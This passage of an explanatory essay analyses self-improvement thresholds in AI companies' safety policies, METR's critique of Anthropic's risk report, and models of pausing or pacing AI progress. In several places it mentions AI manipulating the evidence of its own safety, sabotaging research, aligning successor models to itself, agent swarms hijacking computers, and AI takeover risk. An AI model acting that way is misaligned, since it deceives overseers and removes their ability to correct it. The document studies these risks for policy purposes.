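But a relative threshold can't detect progress that was always fast. If AI had gained 60 index points a year from the beginning, it wouldn't reach Anthropic's speed threshold until it gained 120 in a year. The threshold also tests only for feedback from AI to AI research, so it doesn't count acceleration that comes only from more staff or chips, or a jump due to an idea people had without AI's help. A more capable model might still cross one of the other thresholds.

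OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds from Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest threshold for self-improvement is either an AI that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of progress, such as that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. A lower threshold compares the help AI gives each researcher with that of a capable mid-career engineer. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Later versions may differ. A company whose pace had doubled for a year would have met Anthropic's threshold if AI was the cause, but would be well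 short of OpenAI's fivefold one.

### Sixteen people and a survey

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to apply such a threshold. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Most tests of how well Opus 4.6 worked on its own had become too easy for it, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

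METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as those who put it at zero. Five of the sixteen employees first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. Afterwards, fifteen employees put the chance below 50%, and one had never answered directly. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but noted that following up only the worrying answers could make the risk look lower than it was.

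METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it didn't think Anthropic's evidence was enough. It relied instead on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of use, that the model had automated any important field of research.

METR's other main criticism was that Anthropic was wrong to look for full automation of research, because progress could become enormously faster without it. AI could do all the programming, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on research inputs.

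### From "less than 2" to "met"

By August, Anthropic was reporting on the pace of AI progress itself, and estimated that it had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR later doubted that Anthropic had still been below its threshold in mid-July, but agreed that catastrophic risks from the models at that time were low. In September, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, but still didn't declare the threshold met.

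Anthropic's next statements came in the documents for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner (2026) that lists a bot as co-author, compares three versions of these documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. Anthropic also said in the amended version that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

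METR published its estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in its safety policy. By her summary, Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the cause. METR's findings roughly fit both conditions.

The case is closer than her summary suggests, even if 1.9 counts as 2. METR compared the past year with Anthropic's overall pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest stretch. If the fastest three generations in that period improved 20% faster than the overall pace, the speedup over them is only about 1.6. The other baseline, the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, is about 1.2 times the old pace by the last section's estimate, which also gives a speedup of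 about 1.6. But if AI was already helping significantly before October 2025, the proper baseline is slower and the speedup is larger.

None of this refutes Cotra, because Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling. On 9 November, in the document it published with Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

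Five days earlier, in the statement ETV Bharat published, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the company's speed and its position under the policy. In the filing, Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its own threshold but gave little of its analysis. It didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't share them because Anthropic had redacted them. Outsiders therefore can't check the company's reasoning.

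### What happens after the line

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's plans include ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and an "eyes on everything" state. In that state, it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats from employees or the models.

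The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models won't make even teams backed by the most powerful states much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about level 4 of the five-level scale mentioned earlier. Employees with full access, including the chief executive, should be unable to misuse the models. Developers should also allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence of its own safety, since by then AI may be doing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic says it can't commit to these measures unilaterally, because if a careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace.

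An earlier, firmer version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place and a further assessment had shown that they were sufficient. Under those rules, a late warning could at least delay a release, whereas now it mainly delays plans and reports.

### How far AI moves between tests

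A threshold is useful only if developers test often enough to notice when AI approaches it. Suppose the newest model is some distance below a threshold, and AI crosses the line just after a test. The developer finds out at the next test and then needs the response lag to put safeguards in place. For the safeguards to be ready in time, work on them has to begin while AI is still this far below the line:

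margin = speed × (time between tests + response lag)

With a test every six months and an eight-month lag, the margin has to be 17.5 index points if progress is 15 points a year, and 35 if it is 30 points a year. A developer that keeps the same timetable and margin when progress speeds up will have its safeguards ready too late.

When thezvi reviewed version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company planned a full risk report every three to six months. It would also update the last report when it released a new model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model made an update necessary. He thought three to six months was a long time when new models came out every two months. Internal development has been at least as quick, with three unreleased models finishing training between July and October. At that pace, two or three models could finish training between one full report and the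 next.

Developers can also schedule tests by training computation, for instance every time it triples. Tests then become more frequent if progress speeds up because companies train larger models, but not if it speeds up because of better methods, which is the kind of acceleration METR thinks it found at Anthropic. A third option is to schedule tests by *effective* computation, which is computation multiplied by the efficiency of methods. Anthropic used to have such checkpoints, but thezvi notes that version 3.0 of its policy dropped them.

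The table compares how far AI advances between consecutive tests under each of the three. It is based on Anthropic's example of a normal year, in which computation and methods each contribute a threefold gain, and on the assumption that these gains together are worth 15 index points.

| When developers test | Normal progress | Pace doubles through better methods | Normal progress plus a 40-point jump from a new method |
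|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 15 points | 30 | 55 |
| Every time computation triples | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Every time effective computation grows ninefold | 15 | 15 | 40 to 55 |

Effective computation works best when methods improve steadily, because the tests come every six months instead of every twelve. But someone has to measure how efficient the methods have become, which usually requires testing the models they produce.

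None of these schedules gives warning of a jump. If a jump happens at a random time between six-monthly tests, the next test will come three months later on average. A developer who tests every new model before using it can catch a jump that arrives with a new model, but may still miss one that comes from a new way of using an old model. The margin would also have to grow by the full size of the jump, which nobody knows beforehand.

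Anthropic recently took a small step towards testing before use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for new laws. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Because the wait applies to each of these models, it would happen more often if they arrived faster, whereas a report every few months would have to cover more progress each time. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

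Two weeks is a short time to review a model. METR took more than seven weeks to review one section of the February risk report, which was on an existing model. It officially began on 6 March and delivered the review to Anthropic on 27 April. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the offer is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the level he fears. The six two-week waits would then add up to 84 days. Luisa Rodriguez explains the underlying problem in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*. Each round of self-improvement leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next.

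### Can a speed threshold trigger in time?

Even with frequent tests, it takes time to establish that the pace has changed. Suppose that AI speeds up from 15 to 30 points a year, that a new model arrives every two months, and that scores scatter around the trend by about 3 points. If people know the old pace and the date of the change exactly, the standard error of their estimate of the new speed is

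SE = 3 / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where the tᵢ are the dates of the models in years and t̄ is their average. After eight months and five models, the estimate is accurate to within about 11 points a year, at the usual 95% level. That is just enough to show that the pace has risen at all. It takes a year and seven models to narrow the range to about 7 points and distinguish a doubling from a 1.5-fold speedup. AI has gained 30 points by then. METR's position was much the same after a year of faster progress at Anthropic, since its 95% interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

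The delay is worse if the pace keeps rising. Anthropic defines a doubling by a full year's progress, and when AI is accelerating, the average speed over the past year is always lower than the current speed. The next table assumes that speed starts at the old rate and grows exponentially, and that everyone measures it perfectly. The last column also assumes, arbitrarily, that progress becomes too fast to control at four times the old rate.

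| Time for speed to double | Current speed when a full year first shows a doubling | Time left until speed is four times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2.4 times the old rate | 18 months |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3.7 times | 3 weeks |

A threshold that requires a full year's results works reasonably well if acceleration is gentle, but fails if it is sharp, which is the case people most want to detect. Better measurement wouldn't remove the delay, because the threshold's definition requires waiting for the year's results.

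Anthropic was right to use the word "expect" in its policy, because it avoids this delay by letting a forecast trigger safeguards before benchmark scores confirm the trend. But a forecast also leaves more to the judgement of a company with a commercial interest in the answer. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun working with could help if they see the forecasts and are allowed to report whether they agree. In the spring, Anthropic could still have blocked publication of METR's review entirely. By November, it could only remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed.

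Anthropic's declaration came about 13 months after the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025. If the company's models had been gaining 15 points a year before the acceleration, they gained about 31 in those 13 months. The threshold was triggered too late for the company to prepare for this acceleration, but it may be early enough for the next one if the safeguards follow quickly.

In its policy, Anthropic suggests partly addressing this by adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that call for less demanding safeguards. If speed doubles every 12 months, a full year's progress reaches 1.5 times the old rate about five months before it reaches 2. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, but these would do little harm if it triggered measures that are useful anyway, such as keeping better logs or starting security work that takes a long time.

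## Would slowing down reduce the danger or cause a jump later?

Crossing a threshold in a company's safety policy rarely forces the company to slow down, and many people in the industry want a stronger measure. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress identify three claims in the letter: companies are close to automating AI research, automating it would be very risky, and having the option to slow down would help. Fist and Khan are uncertain how serious the danger is, but they would still develop the ability to slow down, starting with policies that do little harm if the danger turns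 out to be exaggerated.

The option is worth little if people waste the extra time, or if progress comes back faster when the limit ends.

### What would the extra time be for?

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he became convinced that AI has to slow down. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm would be dangerous however quickly AI had advanced, but faster progress would bring it sooner.

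Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently on their own or seriously deceive anyone, so he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do these things, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to test models, find out what happens inside them, and improve how the companies run their operations. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* adds that AI may do most of the alignment research, but that the amount of time it has at each stage still matters.

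Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some cooperation with authoritarian governments. He doesn't want to halt training. Critics wonder about the industry's motives. *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column in The Irish Times, says the companies may want a rest from a hugely expensive race, a cosy cartel, or a way to head off stricter rules. The column supports a slowdown regardless, but predicts that competing companies won't restrain themselves and that governments will cite national security as a reason not to act.

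In his second essay on the subject, Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build advanced AI first and partly because he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes they can. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, if China refused, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing their lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, while Amodei hopes it would take one or two.

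### Four ways to hold AI back

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options to the US government, roughly in order of difficulty.

The easiest option is a temporary pause on improving the best models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies use all their chips to serve customers. Pausing only one part of the work achieves much less. Lifland estimates that if a company delays a pretraining run (the first, very large stage of training) by six weeks but continues its other research, dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later.

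Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to improve capabilities would therefore be paying for research that its competitors could use.

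Such shares slow AI down mostly in the early stage, which is the wrong one, as AI Futures Project admits. In Gan's scenario, going from automated software engineering to AI beyond the best experts takes 18 months at full speed. AI makes the second half of that progress in the last three months, because better models do research faster. If minimum shares stretch the 18 months to 30, they add about 11 months to the first half and less than one month to the second.

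The government could instead restrict which models companies use for AI research, such as allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow research only a little while AI progress is slow, but much more when it is fast. In Gan's scenario, research at the end of the period is ten times as fast as at the beginning with the same chips. Research would run at 79% of the speed it would have with the newest model if AI makes a tenth of the period's progress during the lag, and at 32% if it makes half. Amodei wants a law with a similar but shorter waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

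The most ambitious option is a cap on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might allow no more than a 1% existential risk per company per month. In a worked example, AI Futures Project assumes that full-speed progress over the 18 months has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that a cap could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. A cap of 1% a month is still enormously high by ordinary standards, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours.

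A cap on risk slows companies only when the danger is high, and it rewards them for choosing safer designs. But it depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies will try to influence and a malicious government could abuse. In August, AI Futures Project called this its ideal system, provided the government could run it well. By December, according to Lifland, the group thought it was the wrong way to pace AI for now and preferred caps on the computing power companies use for AI research.

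### What a pause leaves behind

Companies keep their chips during a pause, and factories may go on making more. This can create an *overhang*, a stock of unused chips or ideas that allows a quick gain once a limit on their use ends. Chips that serve customers during the pause count too, because a company can switch them back to research.

Gan assumes that a company's computing power quadruples every year and that research speed rises with its square root. After a year's pause, a company that puts the same share of its chips into research as before therefore works twice as fast as when it stopped. If AI would have reached some level t months after the pause began, with no pause, it now reaches that level after

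12 × log₂(2^(t/12) + 1) months

If t = 0, a year's pause at the start of the 18-month period delays the end by the full twelve months. If t = 18, the end comes after 23.2 months, a delay of only 5.2 months. In that case, once research resumes, AI covers the whole distance in 11.2 months instead of 18, and the dangerous second half in 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

In this model, AI progress speeds up at the restart, but capability doesn't jump. AI is less capable on every later date than it would have been without the pause, though people get less time with each level of AI on the way up. Unlike the surprise doubling in the response-lag model, the restart comes at a known time, so people can prepare safeguards for the faster pace. Ideas developed during the pause are harder to plan for. AI Futures Project warns that companies' engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently,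 and that companies could stockpile training data.

The group worries most about international agreements, because they might last for years or decades and keep a huge number of chips out of capabilities research. If such an agreement collapsed, a very fast takeoff could follow. The group's own proposed agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction".

Gan finds that if nobody learns anything about safety, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to just over 70%. Waiting with a weak model adds little risk, and the company then moves through the stronger ones faster, so people live with each dangerous model for less time. A pause that begins after about month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model that people wait with is already too dangerous.

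The result also depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If it instead rises with the square of speed (ζ = 2 in the earlier notation) and the full-speed risk stays at 75%, the early pause raises the risk to about 78%. The pause leaves the risk unchanged when ζ is about 1.6. ζ hasn't been measured for AI, so nobody knows whether this kind of overhang makes an early pause worse than no pause.

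### The 2023 argument for starting early

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 essay, presents a case for building advanced AI soon. Its two authors didn't fully accept the argument, but wanted to give the strongest version of the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that the safest combination was probably an early AGI and a slow takeoff.

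A slow, continuous takeoff gives people time to respond to each new level of AI. According to the argument, it is also more likely if AI arrives early. In 2023 only a handful of companies, all Western, could build the most advanced models. Most of them took the danger seriously, so they might be able to agree to slow down at the critical point. There were also few spare chips. A ban on large training runs would let chips accumulate, and this overhang might make later progress much more abrupt. Since researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, reaching AGI some months sooner could be worth it for a longer takeoff. A leading company might even use up the overhang deliberately.

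Readers raised several objections, and one argued that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because how fast a takeoff goes depends mostly on the technology. If the technology allows a fast takeoff, a company that hurries will get one and have less time to prepare for it.

Another pointed out that the argument assumes that growth in chips will continue. Chip production depends on a fragile supply chain across many countries, so a few of them could slow it for everybody. In Gan's model, if computing power doesn't grow during a one-year pause, there is no overhang and every later level arrives a full year late.

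A third reader estimated that a pause would lose about three months of later time for every six months gained now. Gan's assumptions give a similar ratio, with twelve months gained at the start and 6.8 lost afterwards. That could still be a good trade if researchers can learn as much from today's models as from later ones, but a bad one if later months are worth several times more.

Amodei's bacteria comparison rests on the same premise as the 2023 argument, that time is most valuable when models are powerful enough for researchers to learn from them. In 2023 this was a reason to reach that stage quickly. Amodei thinks models have since reached it, and if he is right, the same premise is now a reason to slow down.

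### Learning first, then repeating the old path

A government can prevent the fast restart by limiting how many chips each company uses for research afterwards, without destroying chips or stopping factories. Gan studies a plan of this kind, in which a company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year and doesn't improve its models' capabilities. The company then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly one year late.

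Before the delay, the company would have used half its chips for capabilities research. After a wait, it can do the same research with a smaller share:

share = ½ × 4^(−months of waiting/12)

After a year this takes one eighth of the chips, which leaves the rest free for more safety research. Research still speeds up as the models improve, as it would have without the delay, but the overhang doesn't speed it up further.

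Gan starts from an AI Futures Project example that lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when AI is already very capable and progressing quickly. By the end, the hazard is so high that a month at that level would carry a risk of about 70%. Gan's cap is roughly 5% a month for three companies together, and the final model can stay below it only if safety research halves the hazard about 5.8 times.

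At the rate of learning Gan assumes, a company using every chip for safety research needs 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in all. It has 30 months, because Gan allows a delay of at most a year. AI Futures Project thinks China would need about that long to catch up if American companies stopped. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can both stay within the cap and meet the deadline.

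Learning first and then repeating the path works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the risk is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed.

Customers would get no AI services from these companies for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. In a plan with a smaller loss, the company waits only seven and a half months and then serves customers with 39% of its chips. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value and the remaining risk is 8%, but the plan stays within the cap only if safety research is at least as productive as assumed.

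### Where the 8% comes from

The inputs to these results are judgements. AI Futures Project gave the 75% and the 40% "for the sake of example". Gan assumes that a year's pause, with no growth in computing power, would account for the whole difference between them, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research would then have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. That figure is an informed guess about the outcome, converted into a monthly rate. Gan also cites lower estimates of the danger, including a forecast of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

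The results depend most on the assumption that lessons from the first model protect people from all later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value as AI improved, safety research would have to be more productive than Gan assumes for learning first to stay within the cap. Soares and Yudkowsky would expect a much bigger loss, because they think researchers can't learn the most important lessons from models too weak to take control. Gan again assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the scale, and also that companies obey the rules.

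People also disagree about when to slow down. AI Futures Project cares most about extra time late in the period, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time for a year's pause is the start, because what researchers learn then protects people for the whole period. In that scenario, pausing at the start and moving the chips for capabilities research to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, even if companies do only their usual share of safety research afterwards.

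Making safety research three times as productive by the end of the period doesn't change the best date to start a pause. That date moves to month 9.2 only if half the early knowledge also loses its value, and the risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. So in this model, waiting for better AI systems before pausing lowers the risk only a little, while waiting too long raises it a lot. After about month 16.7, a short pause of this kind does more harm than good.

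### Fixed limits and limits that adapt

A government that fixes how companies use their chips knows roughly how long the delay will be, but not how much safer the delay will make people. If it caps the risk instead, it can't be sure how long the delay will be. In Gan's scenario, a cap that causes a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity of safety research causes a 25-month delay if that research is half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it is a quarter as productive. So no government could promise both to respect the cap and to stay ahead of a rival that is a year behind.

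A monthly cap also limits the total risk less than it appears to. A cap of 5% a month would allow a 77% risk of catastrophe over 30 months, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The risk under Gan's plans is much lower only because the hazard stays far below the cap most of the time.

If safety research achieves nothing, some kinds of slowing down are harmful, as the hazard formula implied. Minimum shares for customers and safety raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous. (To cause a year's delay in the scenario, the lag has to be 21 months.)

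Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work. They differ, for example, in whether the research becomes more productive as AI improves and whether danger continues after the 18 months.

| Measure | Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Year's pause, with research chips moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
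| Lag on the models used for research | From a fall of 36 to a rise of 12 |
| Monthly risk cap | From a fall of 74 to a rise of 24 |

Two measures always helped, and both move chips into safety research early. The cap could do the most good but also the most harm, because it slows AI only once the models are dangerous.

Since nobody knows which version is right, a sensible limit would change as people learn. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways people might learn about a technology's dangers. Their result applies to new technologies in general and doesn't provide a numerical limit for AI.

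In 2023, Altman and two of his OpenAI colleagues suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. As a hypothetical example, suppose the highest permitted score on the Epoch index rises by 15 points a year. If a jump produces a model 10 points above the limit, nobody can use it for eight months, which is the same as the response lag in the earlier example. Regulators could raise the limit faster if safety research went well, or hold it steady after a bad surprise.

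For this to work, somebody has to measure the model before the company uses it. A national regulator could send evaluators, but rival countries would have to trust each other. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement to SALT, the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that missiles can be counted by satellite, while a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Limits on chips are easier to check but control capability less directly, since better methods can get more capability from the same chips.

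### Does pacing only postpone an explosion?

In his November post on Noahpinion, Smith argues that slowing AI down can't prevent an intelligence explosion. If some level of capability sets it off, AI will reach that level eventually. Halving the speed of progress would only delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe governments could arrange one.

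Smith is right about the date, but people may know more by then. If safety research halves the danger every year, two extra years cut the danger at the start of the explosion to a quarter, and five cut it to about 3%. If research takes ten years to halve the danger, two extra years remove only 13% of it. If Smith is also right that alignment research couldn't keep up with an explosion, what researchers learn beforehand matters even more, as long as it still applies.

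Limits can also slow the explosion itself, because AI systems doing research still need chips and permission to use the newest models. The table takes the earlier example of an explosion, in which each 15 points take half as long as the last, and compares it with halving the speed throughout, and with a rule that companies may use a model for research only once it is three months old. (It assumes that the pace depends only on the best model they are allowed to use.)

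| Points gained | No limit | Half the speed throughout | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 12 |
| 30 | Month 18 | Month 36 | Month 19.5 |
| 60 | Month 22.5 | Month 45 | Month 27 |
| 90 | Month 23.6 | Month 47.3 | Month 30 |

Without a limit, AI goes from 30 points to 90 in under six months. With the lag, this takes ten and a half months, almost as long as at half speed, but AI reaches 90 points only about six months late, compared with almost two years late at half speed. Lifland's more detailed model shows a similar pattern for Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to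 it throughout.

Smith also worries that during an explosion, a superintelligent AI would do the alignment research and decide its own alignment. A lag helps a little with this too, because it gives people time to examine each model before it can influence its successors. AI Futures Project supports a lag partly because it delays when AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

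But the lag doesn't stop the explosion. In the example, AI is gaining 20 points a *month* by month 30. If three months aren't enough to tell whether a model is safe, the rule only spreads the same danger over a longer period. Regulators would then have to lengthen the wait or stop altogether, which Smith considers impossible. A country acting alone could do this only while its lead lasted. However, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead if it limited American companies' computing power or automated research.

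### Which measure for which danger

The measures differ in how well they deal with steady speed, a change of speed and a jump. No limit on the pace can rule out a jump from an unexpected new method, so the AI Futures Project also wants companies to have plans ready for a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected.

| Measure | Steady, fast progress | Change of speed | Jump |
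|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stops it for a while | Causes one at the restart if unused chips have built up | Prevents jumps from new training, but not from new ways of using existing models |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Slows it, mostly at lower levels of capability | Reduces the new speed, but the pace can still multiply | Little protection if a new method needs few chips |
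| Lag on the models used for research | Little effect if AI contributes little to research | Works best when AI is speeding up its own development | Doesn't prevent one, but keeps the new model out of research for a time |
| Monthly risk cap | Slows it only when assessors judge the danger high | Tightens as danger grows, if assessors notice in time | Works only if assessors required precautions beforehand |
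| Learning first, then repeating the old path | Delays it by the length of the learning period | Prevents an extra one at the restart, but keeps the original acceleration | Helps if the lessons still apply to the new model |
| Adaptive speed limit | Sets the fastest permitted pace | Holds the pace down until regulators raise the limit | Makes a model above the limit wait, if somebody tests it before use |
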